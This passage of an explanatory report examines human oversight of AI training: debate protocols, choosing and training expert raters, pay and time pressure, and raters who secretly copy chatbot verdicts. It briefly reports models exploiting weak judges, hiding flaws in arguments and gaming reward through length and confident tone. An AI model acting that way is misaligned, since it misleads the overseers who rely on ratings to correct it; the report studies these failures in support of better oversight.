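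The theorem also requires that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and that the human verdicts in the last round are reliable. The result holds on average over questions, so it doesn't guarantee the right verdict on each one. It also proves only that a good estimator exists, and the construction in the proof uses the true answers, which a developer wouldn't have. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a shorter account by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Irving adds that the two debaters must be similar models, since a stronger prover could hide things from the estimator. Barnes, who first described the problem of obfuscated arguments, praises the mathematics there but doesn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of the problem. She says the protocol doesn't solve her original examples.

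An early attempt to train models this way failed. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used reading-comprehension questions and started both debaters from a model with one billion parameters. The models settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can learn. The experiment shows that attempts to put the protocol into practice can fail, but it is a weak test of the theory because the models were very small and the estimator was trained to match stronger models' verdicts instead of on the protocol's own reward.

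### Where a computer can do the checking

The first version of the theorem defined stability with the wrong kind of probability, and three researchers who later became coauthors found and fixed the error. Mathematical proofs also fit the protocol poorly, because a single wrong step can invalidate the conclusion, so a stable argument may not exist. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require debaters to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A proof that passes is valid, so a debater can't hide a gap in it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

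Readers of a proof in ordinary prose depend on someone finding the errors. A wrong sign in a long derivation is easy to overlook, though easy to confirm once someone points it out. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* describes how experts found an error in a proof that had previously seemed sound, one of OpenAI's attempts at First Proof, a challenge with ten research-level problems. A complete formal proof of the intended theorem can't contain an unnoticed sign error.

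Programs are an intermediate case. A failing test proves that there is a bug, but passing tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. Few of the outputs that raters judge come with anything as strong as a formal proof:

| Rating task | Confirming a reported flaw | Ruling out hidden flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | Automatic | Automatic, if the formal statement is the intended one |
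| Proof in ordinary prose | Usually quick for an expert | Requires checking every step |
| Program | Quick if the critique includes a failing input | Tests cover only the cases tried |
| Summary of a short text | Quick, by comparing it with the text | Feasible by reading everything carefully |
| Research report with citations | Quick for an invented source, slower for a misused one | Requires reading the sources and searching for missing ones |
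| Long-term plan or policy advice | Often disputed among experts | No reliable method |

Much of the early evidence for critiques comes from tasks in the easier rows. Saunders and colleagues note that their summarization task took people at most about ten minutes and that the results might not carry over to harder tasks. For tasks in the last row, even confirming a reported flaw can be difficult. For example, a critique of a plan to stop climate change may depend on an economic forecast, and judging that forecast may require predicting the effects of climate change.

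## Choosing expert raters and training them

A rater who knows the subject can confirm a reported flaw faster and is more likely to find one that nobody has reported. A tax lawyer reading an answer about capital gains knows which exemptions people get wrong and where to look up the current rule. A rater without that background has to rely mostly on how fluent and confident the answer sounds.

### What crowd raters miss in confident answers

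Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much tone affects raters. They had five language models summarize news, describe products and answer how-to questions, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers recruited through Prolific marked the errors in 1,500 answers. The researchers carefully annotated 300 of these themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, that each group marked as factually wrong.

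| Hidden instruction | Crowd raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd raters marked half as many errors in authoritative answers as in ordinary ones, although the researchers found slightly more errors in the authoritative answers. The researchers' percentages are rough, because they checked about 60 answers per style and knew the hypothesis. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for these limitations to explain.

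These crowd raters had perfect approval ratings from earlier jobs, and their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence per pair of answers, which typically came to over £13 an hour. At that rate, they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error, so they could hardly have looked up every claim. The experiment therefore shows what careful checking adds, but it can't separate the effect of care from that of subject knowledge.

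Experts also tend to judge by the same standard. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts and crowdworkers rated replies to people describing their troubles. In 48% of the conversations where the experts' median rating was that a reply dismissed the person's feelings, at least one crowdworker rated it as validating or understanding. No two experts disagreed this way. A shared standard makes the training signal less noisy, though experts who learned the same conventions may also overlook the same things.

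### Where expert knowledge runs out

GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, gives a sense of how much subject knowledge matters. Specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists in the same field tried to answer them. So did skilled people from outside the field, who could search the web. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, the outsiders got only 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. Yet they spent over 35 minutes per question on average and could earn large bonuses for correct answers, GPQA's lead author reports in a post on an NYU website.

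The specialists agreed with the question's author 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later acknowledged. Faulty questions caused some of the remaining disagreements, but the lead author also notes that experts in the same subfield can know different things. A developer who hires a physicist to rate answers about quantum computing may therefore get someone who can't judge them.

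Current models score much higher. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answers 96.3% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset, and Vals AI no longer adds new models to its *GPQA Diamond* page because the scores have saturated. The 65% isn't directly comparable because it comes from the full set, while Diamond contains questions on which the specialists agreed or made a clear mistake. Even so, when a model scores 96%, specialists have little to correct on questions like these.

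A rater's job is easier than a GPQA participant's in one respect, because the rater is given an answer and its supporting argument. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that checking a long solution is often hard even for specialists. They assembled solutions with expert-annotated errors in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. On some of these tasks, experts did better than the best models of early 2025. That lead may not have lasted. In the code study by McAleese and colleagues, AI critics had already found more bugs than professional contractors.

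Experts can at least say when they don't know enough to judge a response. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), an experienced annotator and a specialist in code and mathematics checked revised model responses. They labeled some examples "unfamiliar" and couldn't guarantee that the revisions had introduced no new faults. Raters should be able to mark examples as unfamiliar, because someone who has to guess will probably choose the more polished answer.

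Expert judgment can also depend on cues that fine-tuning a model removes. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from graduate writing programs and 516 college-educated general readers to compare human and AI imitations of famous authors. When the models worked from a prompt, the writers strongly preferred the human imitations, while general readers chose the AI excerpt for quality in 50 to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the writers chose the AI excerpt 58% of the time and the general readers 70%.

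Literary quality has no ground truth, so the fine-tuned excerpts may really have been better. But dense clichés were part of what had put the trained readers off, and fine-tuning reduced them. If experts recognize weak answers by a stylistic habit, preference training can remove that habit without otherwise improving the answers.

### Selecting raters by what they can do

Testing raters on the actual task is a better way to choose them than relying on credentials. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), raters judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who declared expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't. Local students who had a background in English and spoke it as a second language were right 80.8% of the time. The researchers suspect that the platform's "English language" category didn't make clear that they wanted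 people who knew linguistics.

A qualification test asks candidates to rate examples with known answers before they start paid work. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), 230 people took a test in marking errors in AI-written text, and 50 qualified. Most candidates failed even though the pass mark was modest, an F1 score above 0.5. F1 combines the share of known errors that a candidate finds with the share of the candidate's marks that are correct. A candidate could pass by finding just over half of the errors, with just over half of their marks correct.

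The choice of test examples matters as much as the pass mark. Raters who miss convincing mistakes can still pass a test full of obvious ones. The test should include wrong answers that have already fooled people, along with correct answers written in the same confident style. Without those correct answers, candidates can pass by distrusting anything that sounds confident, and training on their ratings would penalize good answers.

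### Guidelines, practice and known tricks

Most training for raters starts with written guidelines. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), people who rated AI feedback on stories first worked through detailed instructions and examples, then had to pass a quiz on three expert-annotated stories. After every batch, the researchers checked how often each rater agreed with the others and how long they took, and graded the outliers' work by hand. They threw out the work of raters who failed these checks and had other people redo about 360 responses.

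Guidelines alone don't stop raters' judgment of one kind of error from affecting their judgment of another. Hosking and colleagues told raters to judge each kind separately, and planted some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although an off-topic answer is no more likely to be false. The researchers think precise instructions, many examples and a trained group of raters would reduce this effect, but they didn't test this.

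Few studies seem to have directly measured how much better raters detect errors after training. The closest recent experiment tested a different skill, telling AI-written text from human writing. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers each judged 17 pairs of texts. Those who learned after every pair whether they had been right averaged 65.1% correct, while those who got their results only at the end averaged 55.4%. With immediate feedback, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair. Without it, people didn't improve, and they did worse than chance when they felt most certain.

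Many participants assumed that the text they found easier to read was the human one, but those who received feedback also relied less on this misleading rule of thumb. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were almost eight times higher when the assumption was true than when it was false. With feedback, they were about three times higher. Feedback might similarly help raters who mistake fluency for accuracy, and a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking also found gains from practice.

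*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) cites earlier research in which people who saw more mixed human and AI content online were apparently no better at telling the two apart. Working with AI text may help more. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* that five people who regularly wrote or edited with AI models recognized 92.7% of AI-written articles without any training. Four people without this experience recognized 56.7% and mistook about half of the human-written articles for AI, yet they were nearly as confident. The difference is very large, though the groups were tiny.

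Examples of known tricks are probably the most useful part of a training course. Milička and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that compared three kinds of brief instruction in spotting AI text. Only training with examples had a significant effect. For preference training, a developer could collect examples of tricks that have already fooled raters, such as invented statistics, real quotations that don't support the claim, and programs that pass only simple tests.

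These examples go out of date as the policy changes. Russell and colleagues hired five experienced raters, one of whom recognized 87 to 100% of AI articles in the first three rounds, partly by treating informal writing as a sign of a human author. This rater's detection rate fell to 16.7% on articles by o1-Pro, which OpenAI released during the study, and to zero when the researchers had the model disguise its style. Raters therefore need fresh examples from the policy they are judging.

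### A few experts or many cheaper raters

Specialists can cost $150 an hour or more, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Their time also has other uses. Fortune (2026) reports that contractors for Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for AI work, help create the tasks and rubrics for grading models. A developer could instead hire several cheaper raters for each output and take a majority vote.

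As with the polished wrong answer that 60% of raters prefer, voting doesn't help when raters make the same mistake. Suppose three raters are each right 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 ≈ 0.844

If three raters are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 84.4% of the time. If all three make their mistakes on the same outputs, the majority is right only 75% of the time, and the developer gains no accuracy from paying for the two extra raters.

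Real raters fall somewhere in between, so their average accuracy can be misleading. Suppose four in five outputs are ordinary, and each rater judges these correctly 85% of the time. The rest have well-hidden flaws, and each rater judges them correctly only 35% of the time. Each rater is then 75% accurate overall, and a majority vote among three raises accuracy to 80.8%. But on the outputs with hidden flaws, the vote lowers accuracy from 35% to 28%.

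Voting worked very well for Russell and colleagues because their experienced raters looked for different things. Individually, they misjudged between 4% and 21% of the 300 articles, but the majority misjudged only one. When o1-Pro fooled one rater, the other four outvoted that rater. In the one article the majority misjudged, the three raters who paid most attention to vocabulary and sentence structure hadn't found enough clues of that kind. A panel of raters with different backgrounds and habits is therefore better than an equally large panel whose members all took the same course.

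A majority vote is also a bad way to collect reports of hidden flaws. If each of three raters has an independent 30% chance of finding a flaw, at least one will find it 66% of the time, but a majority will find it only 22% of the time. This may partly explain the low error counts in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, which took the most common of four verdicts on each answer. It would be better to let any rater raise an objection and have someone else check it.

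Suppose that one specialist costs as much as seven ordinary raters and is right about 90% of ordinary outputs and 60% of those with hidden flaws. With the same mix of outputs as before, the specialist's overall accuracy is 84%, and a majority vote of the seven reaches 83%. Although these totals are nearly equal, the seven would be right about only 20% of the outputs with hidden flaws. The specialist is the better buy for preference training, because training favors the flaws that raters miss.

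Many developers will still want cheap raters for most of the work and experts for the difficult cases. They can find some of these cases by looking for disagreement among raters, but a very convincing wrong answer produces little disagreement. Experts should therefore spend some of their time checking randomly chosen outputs that every cheaper rater approved.

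## How pay and quotas affect how carefully raters work

Specialists who could find a hidden flaw still have to spend time looking for it. Whether that is worthwhile for them depends on how they are paid, how long they may spend on each task, and what happens if they make mistakes.

### How AI companies buy rating work

AI companies often get raters through vendors such as GlobalLogic and Telus or platforms such as Mercor, and some vendors use subcontractors. HR Grapevine (2025) reports that when raters of Google's AI complained about their treatment, Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for working conditions. The company that needs careful ratings therefore may not set the terms that affect how carefully raters work.

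Some projects pay by the hour and others by the task, sometimes with a bonus for volume or accuracy. On December 5, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* listed 4,968 openings, with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour and a typical range of $35 to $150. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reports that platforms offer many professionals $100 an hour or more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes advertisements offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour.

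Rates for similar work vary widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares each platform's median advertised rate over the four weeks to December 4, 2026:

| Field | Highest-paying platform | Lowest-paying platform |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
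| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |
| Work in English, any field | $160 (Alignerr) | $12 (OpenTrain AI) |

Platforms hire in different countries, which explains part of the gap. But even among jobs open to US residents, median rates in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 to $300.

Raters can earn much less than the advertised rate because they often spend unpaid time training or waiting for tasks. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South who worked 22.7 hours a week on average, 7.8 of them unpaid. At that ratio, an advertised $15 an hour comes to about $9.80.

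The work can also end suddenly. More than 200 contractors who evaluated Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning in 2025, according to a WIRED report that Goreja (2025) summarizes. In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes learning from an automated email in the middle of the night that a project was over.

### Time limits and unclear standards

The most detailed recent account of these conditions in the United States is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. The union is a local of the Communications Workers of America and represents Alphabet's contractors as well as its employees. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints, and they openly argue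 for stronger labor rights. The sample also included content moderators and search raters, so the percentages don't describe preference raters in general.

The median wage was $15 an hour. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of that group said the time was often too short for accurate work. One contractor on Google projects checked facts all day with five minutes per task. A former worker for Outlier, another platform, said they had five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback.

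Google's raters had complained of similar limits before. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites a 2023 Bloomberg report that people rating the chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, sometimes had as little as three minutes per task. Pay started at $14 an hour, or 70 cents for a three-minute task.

Many workers also didn't know what counted as good work. Only 14% told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the standards for keeping their job were completely clear. Some never learned why a reviewer had rejected their work, so they couldn't improve. About a quarter received no pay for training, and more than half received none for taking qualification tests. Nearly half said they were assigned tasks at least several times a week that they weren't adequately trained for. Google had earlier encouraged raters to skip answers that required expertise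 they lacked, but in late 2024 it told them to rate the parts they understood. The change makes it harder for raters to admit that they can't judge an answer.

### What a rater gains by rushing

If a task pays $1, a rater who spends ten minutes on each task earns $6 an hour, and one who spends three minutes earns $20. The seven minutes saved on each task are worth $2.33 if the rater can use them to earn $20 an hour.

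To discourage rushing, the developer could make 5% of tasks gold questions, which have known answers, and penalize raters who fail them. If haste adds 15 percentage points to the failure rate on these questions, each rushed task adds 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075 expected failures. Care then pays only if

0.0075 × penalty > $2.33, or penalty > $311

The penalty for one failure must therefore exceed the pay for 311 tasks. Doubling the share of gold questions would halve this figure, but raters would spend more time on outputs whose quality the developer already knows.

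The $311 threshold applies if the rater can earn $20 an hour elsewhere without risking further penalties. If the only alternative is to rush through more of the same tasks, the threshold is lower. A rater who rushes through twenty tasks an hour earns $20 but has 0.15 extra failures on average. Assuming the careful rater never fails, a penalty of about $93 per failure is enough to bring the rushing rater's earnings below the careful rater's $6.

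Platforms are more likely to suspend or remove raters than to fine them. The rater's loss depends on how much more the job pays than their next best option and how much work it would have provided. If the job pays $2 an hour more and provides 29 hours of work a week, the median in the union survey, removal costs the rater $58 a week, and the loss takes more than five weeks to reach $311. A rater who expects the project to end next week has much less to lose, and one who earns only $6 an hour when working carefully may lose nothing.

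The threat of removal also gives raters a reason to be careful only if they believe it depends on the quality of their work. One respondent with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that people were "randomly let go" whether or not they did a good job.

Rewarding correct answers to gold questions can give raters even more reason to rush. In the example, a careful rater sees an average of 0.3 gold questions an hour and passes them all. A rater who rushes sees one an hour and passes it 85% of the time, and so collects nearly three times as many bonuses. As long as there are enough tasks to rush through, no bonus per correct answer, however large, will make careful work pay better than rushing.

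The bonus has to depend on the share of correct answers over a fixed period. In a 40-hour week, the careful rater completes 240 tasks and the rushed one 800. At $1 per task, the careful rater needs a weekly accuracy bonus of more than $560 to earn more than the rushed one. That brings the careful rater's pay to more than $800 a week, or over $3.33 for each ten-minute judgment, so the developer still pays for the extra time.

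### What changes with hourly pay

A rater paid $20 an hour earns $3.33 in ten minutes whether they make one careful judgment or three quick ones, so rushing no longer raises their income. But hourly pay also rewards working slowly, and a vendor can't easily tell whether a rater is checking a citation or taking a break.

Vendors therefore monitor their workers. Salomons had to install surveillance software before starting, and the platform used the time spent on each task to measure performance. If a task took too long, the tool gave it to someone else. Salomons, who was used to delaying a launch for weeks to fix a bug, called time limits on work that needs accuracy "a crazy reverse incentive".

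A strict time limit can make an hourly wage work like pay per task. One Telus worker described having five minutes to review a video that could last three hours, and receiving only five minutes' pay for ten minutes' work. At $14 an hour, the task would pay $1.17, so a rater who spent ten minutes on it would earn the equivalent of $7 an hour. On some Outlier projects, a task expired after an hour and paid nothing if the worker hadn't finished. A rater who found a suspicious claim in the 55th minute would risk losing the whole hour's pay by investigating it.

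Time limits also affect which outputs receive careful judgments. Over 60% of the workers with time targets said they had skipped tasks or passed them on because the target was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. The skipped tasks are likely to be long or difficult ones, where flaws are easiest to hide. If conscientious raters are the ones skipping them, the tasks go to raters willing to judge them quickly.

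Pressure on the vendor can also push raters to work faster. A contractor on Google projects recalled a manager warning raters to get their times down because the vendor hadn't yet secured the project. A developer who wants careful work should check the vendor's targets as well as the raters' wages. It would be better to base targets on how long careful raters take with outputs of similar length and difficulty, and to pay for extra time that a reviewer finds reasonable.

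### Why hurried raters make the same mistakes

A rater with three minutes may not be able to open every source or test a program properly, but can easily see whether an answer is long, neatly formatted and confidently worded. Other rushed raters notice the same features, so their mistakes tend to favor the same answers.

Suppose one answer is polished but wrong, the other is plain but right, and 60% of raters are in a hurry. The careful raters choose the wrong answer 10% of the time. If the hurried raters choose at random, 34% of ratings favor the wrong answer (0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 50%), and training still favors the right one. But if 80% of the hurried raters choose the polished answer, 52% of ratings favor the wrong answer, and it earns the higher reward.

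When hurried raters judge answers by length and confidence, the problem can be hard to notice at first because these cues are often useful. A longer answer may be more complete, and a confident one may come from a model that knows the subject, so hurried raters can do well on ordinary outputs. During training, though, the policy can learn to add length and confidence without improving the content.

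A reward model can learn such cues easily, since every answer has a length and a tone, while factual errors differ from one answer to the next. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that much of the rise in reward during RLHF in the settings they studied came from longer answers. Training with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over the starting model. These results show how readily training exploits a simple cue, but the researchers didn't test whether raters preferred longer answers because they were in a hurry.

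### Experiments on pay and quality

Higher pay doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts paid different amounts to workers who put traffic-camera images in order on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Workers who were paid more completed more tasks but weren't more accurate. They also thought their work was worth more, so they apparently felt no better paid than the workers who earned less.

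How people earned the money mattered more. In a second experiment, with word puzzles, workers did better work for less pay when they were paid for each completed puzzle than when they were paid for each word. Mason and Watts call this a quota, but unlike the time quotas that raters face, it rewards finishing the whole job. A developer could likewise pay raters for each complete check of an answer, including its sources, but someone would have to verify the checks.

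Accuracy bonuses can also work. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) found that bonuses for good work improved quality on some Mechanical Turk tasks, such as proofreading, but not on others. The bonus had to be large enough for workers to notice, and extra effort had to be able to improve the result. Extra effort can help a rater check a quotation, but it may not help them judge an advanced physics argument if they don't know the physics. Large bonuses didn't make up for missing knowledge when people from outside the field attempted GPQA questions.

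Raters can be paid for agreeing with each other even when the correct answers aren't known. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011), Shaw, Horton and Chen tested social and financial incentives on a website-analysis task. Workers were more accurate when they had a financial reason to think about how their peers would answer, while most of the other incentives had little effect. Paying for agreement is risky in preference training, however, because a rater who finds a well-hidden flaw will often be in the minority and would be penalized for reporting it.

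These experiments involved small sums and simple tasks, so they are weak evidence of how lawyers earning $400 an hour would respond to pay. They also measured only how pay affects people who have already accepted a task. Better pay can attract and keep more capable raters, even if it doesn't make individual raters work harder.

### Raters who use chatbots secretly

Raters can use a chatbot to rush without their work looking rushed. If it cuts a $1 task from ten minutes to one, the rater's earnings rise from $6 to $60 an hour. Raters paid by the hour can use it to meet otherwise impossible time targets.

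Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for 404 Media that OpenAI's vendors have dismissed several contractors for using AI to do their work. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents, one of which indicated that the projects could involve more than ten thousand people. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using AI for "a little boost" and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes people when it confirms a violation. These accounts do not establish how common the practice is.

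*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) used keystroke records and a text classifier to estimate that 33 to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers asked to summarize medical abstracts had used a language model. In a later experiment, described in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, researchers asked workers not to use one and made it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste. Together, these measures roughly halved the estimated rate, from about 30%.

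Reviewers who look for AI use on OpenAI's projects aren't allowed to use detection software, which is described as unreliable in the internal instructions. Instead, they look for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and work finished very quickly. They also can't tell contractors why they are suspicious, since this would make cheating easier to hide. But an honest contractor who doesn't know the reasons can't answer a mistaken accusation. These signs are also mostly useful for written work. If a rater only has to choose between answers A and B, a choice copied from a chatbot looks the same as the rater's own, and the rater can hide how quickly they worked by waiting a few minutes before clicking.

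When raters secretly copy a chatbot's verdicts, the developer doesn't get the independent human judgments it thinks it is buying. If three of five raters copy the same chatbot, the chatbot decides every majority vote, and the other two raters can't correct its mistakes. The chatbot may also miss the same errors as the policy, especially if both come from the same company. A copied verdict may well be right, though, and on some tasks the chatbot will be more accurate than the rater.

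Deliberate sabotage by a few raters may do less harm than many raters consulting the same chatbot. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox about sometimes choosing answers at random or picking the worst one on purpose. If raters normally choose the right answer 90% of the time, and one in ten starts choosing whichever answer seems worse, the right answer still gets 82% of the ratings. This weakens the training signal but doesn't reverse it. When many raters consult the same chatbot, a single mistake by the chatbot can produce a majority for the wrong answer.

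## How much longer rating time and structured deliberation help

A developer who pays for careful work can also give raters more time for each judgment. How much this helps depends on why raters miss flaws. Extra time can help when raters run out of time before reaching flaws they would have recognized, but a rater who lacks the knowledge to recognize a flaw could study it for an hour without noticing anything wrong.

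### A simple model of the search

As an illustration, suppose that a rater's chance of finding a flaw within t minutes is

c(1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here c is the share of flaws that the rater could ever recognize, and τ is the time the rater needs to find 63% of those. With c = 0.6 and τ = 5 minutes, the chance of finding a flaw is 27% at 3 minutes, 52% at 10 and 60% at 50. Going from 3 to 10 minutes adds 25 percentage points, but going from 10 to 50 adds only 8, and no amount of time would let the rater find the other 40% of flaws.

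These values are invented, but research on how soldiers find targets in a landscape uses the same formula. According to *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019), the chance of success rises along this curve to a ceiling that is often below 1, even with unlimited time. The ceiling also varies widely between observers. In one experiment with 42 people, the best observers' ceilings were 36% or 76% above the average, depending on the type of imagery.

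Training can change both τ and c. If the policy learns to write longer or more tangled answers and τ doubles to 10 minutes, raters catch 38% of flaws in ten minutes instead of 52%, and doubling the rating time restores the old rate. If it instead learns to make mistakes that raters don't understand and c falls to 0.3, raters catch 26% in ten minutes and only 30% with unlimited time. Longer rating time therefore helps against exploits that rely on long or tangled answers, but has little effect on those that rely on the rater's ignorance.

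In the model, adding a second rater helps more than doubling the first rater's time only if the second can recognize flaws the first cannot. One rater with twenty minutes finds 59% of the flaws. Two raters with ten minutes each also find 59% between them if they can recognize the same flaws, but 77% if what one can recognize is independent of what the other can.

A developer can estimate c and τ by giving raters different time limits on outputs with known flaws. Suppose raters catch 38% of the flaws in five minutes and 52% in ten. The second five minutes added 14 points, about 37% as much as the first five. If each further five minutes adds 37% as much as the previous five, the total levels off at 60%. Real outputs mix easy and difficult flaws, so the curve may rise quickly at first and then keep rising slowly for longer than this estimate suggests.

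### Reading speed in code inspection

Software engineers have measured the effect of reviewing speed for decades. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analyzed two data sets, of 371 and 246 programs, in which developers had reviewed their own work. Slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects, even after accounting for the developers' ability. Developers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in their code. At 200 lines an hour, a 500-line program takes two and a half hours to review, far longer than the time limits raters described in the union survey.

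*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports an even larger difference within one organization. Developers who checked their own code at over 700 lines an hour found 14% of the defects, while colleagues who inspected code at a little over 200 lines an hour found 68%. Speed can't fully explain this difference. The colleagues spent about 3.5 times as long per line but found almost five times the share of defects, and in the model above, spending 3.5 times as long can raise the detection rate by a factor of at most 3.5. The colleagues probably also recognized mistakes that the developers couldn't see in their own code.

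*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, with 374 that missed one. Reviews that took longer were more likely to catch the defect. Reviewers were more likely to miss it if the change touched many directories or if they had many other reviews to do. These are correlations, and finding a serious problem may itself make a review take longer.

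More time helps only if reviewers spend it on the flaws that matter. *The End of Code Review* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which reviewers' comments were mostly about style, small improvements and the author's intentions. One study of Microsoft concluded that code reviews there "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors in logic. A rater with ten extra minutes could likewise spend them on an answer's formatting.

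Neither this research nor the main experiments on preference training varied the time at random. Wen and colleagues tried only one time limit for each task, and their raters used nearly all of it. In the code study by McAleese and colleagues, contractors missed bugs even after a median of 50 minutes.

### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

Extra time can make raters more certain of a wrong answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 British freelancers far more time than most preference raters get. Over several weeks, each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. Experts had verified the correct answers.

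Participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then saw an answer and explanation from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". The model was right 75% of the time. Participants revised their estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of six questions, written by the same model, to guide their research.

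The guidance didn't help. Participants who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did slightly worse than they would have by accepting every answer the model gave.

Twenty minutes of research made participants more confident in the model's answer on average, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

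Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports existing beliefs. Participants began by assuming that the model was probably right, and many treated a failure to find a contradiction as proof that it was. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another understood too little of the legal material to reach a conclusion and sided with the model because it was usually right.

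Some increase in confidence is reasonable when a search turns up nothing. Suppose that the model is right 75% of the time, and that research exposes 40% of its wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. After an unsuccessful search, the chance that the answer is right is

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6) ≈ 83%

A rater who reasons this way will reject the 40% of wrong answers in which the search exposes a mistake and be 83% confident in the other 60%. The rater's average confidence in wrong answers therefore falls from 75% to 50%. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose, so participants must have either overestimated how likely their research was to expose a mistake or misread what they found.

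The list of research questions could have corrected this by pointing participants to the weak spots. But when experts examined the lists for the twelve questions the model got wrong, they thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer, and only 55% of those the model had marked as high priority. Some participants may also have worked through the list mechanically instead of thinking about what could be wrong.

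The extended version, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports that participants earned $17.50 per question, and those in the second wave could earn another $15 for each correct answer. Their research still made them more confident in wrong answers. They could also take more than 20 minutes, but few did. Ten other people did the research without seeing the model's answers. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%.

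The group was small, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that seeing the model's answer pulled people's accuracy toward the model's, helping the weakest participants and holding back the strongest. After a reanalysis of an earlier, more optimistic experiment, Recchia and colleagues similarly suspected that people had done well partly by deferring to the model whenever they didn't know the answer.

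Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to simple methods, two-option questions and people without expertise in the subject. They say that the bias may be weaker with expert judges or easier checks, and that their results are weak evidence about more elaborate oversight. The experiment had no group with less research time, so it doesn't measure how 20 minutes compares with five. They suggest testing whether extra time helps or hurts when the judge's initial belief is wrong.

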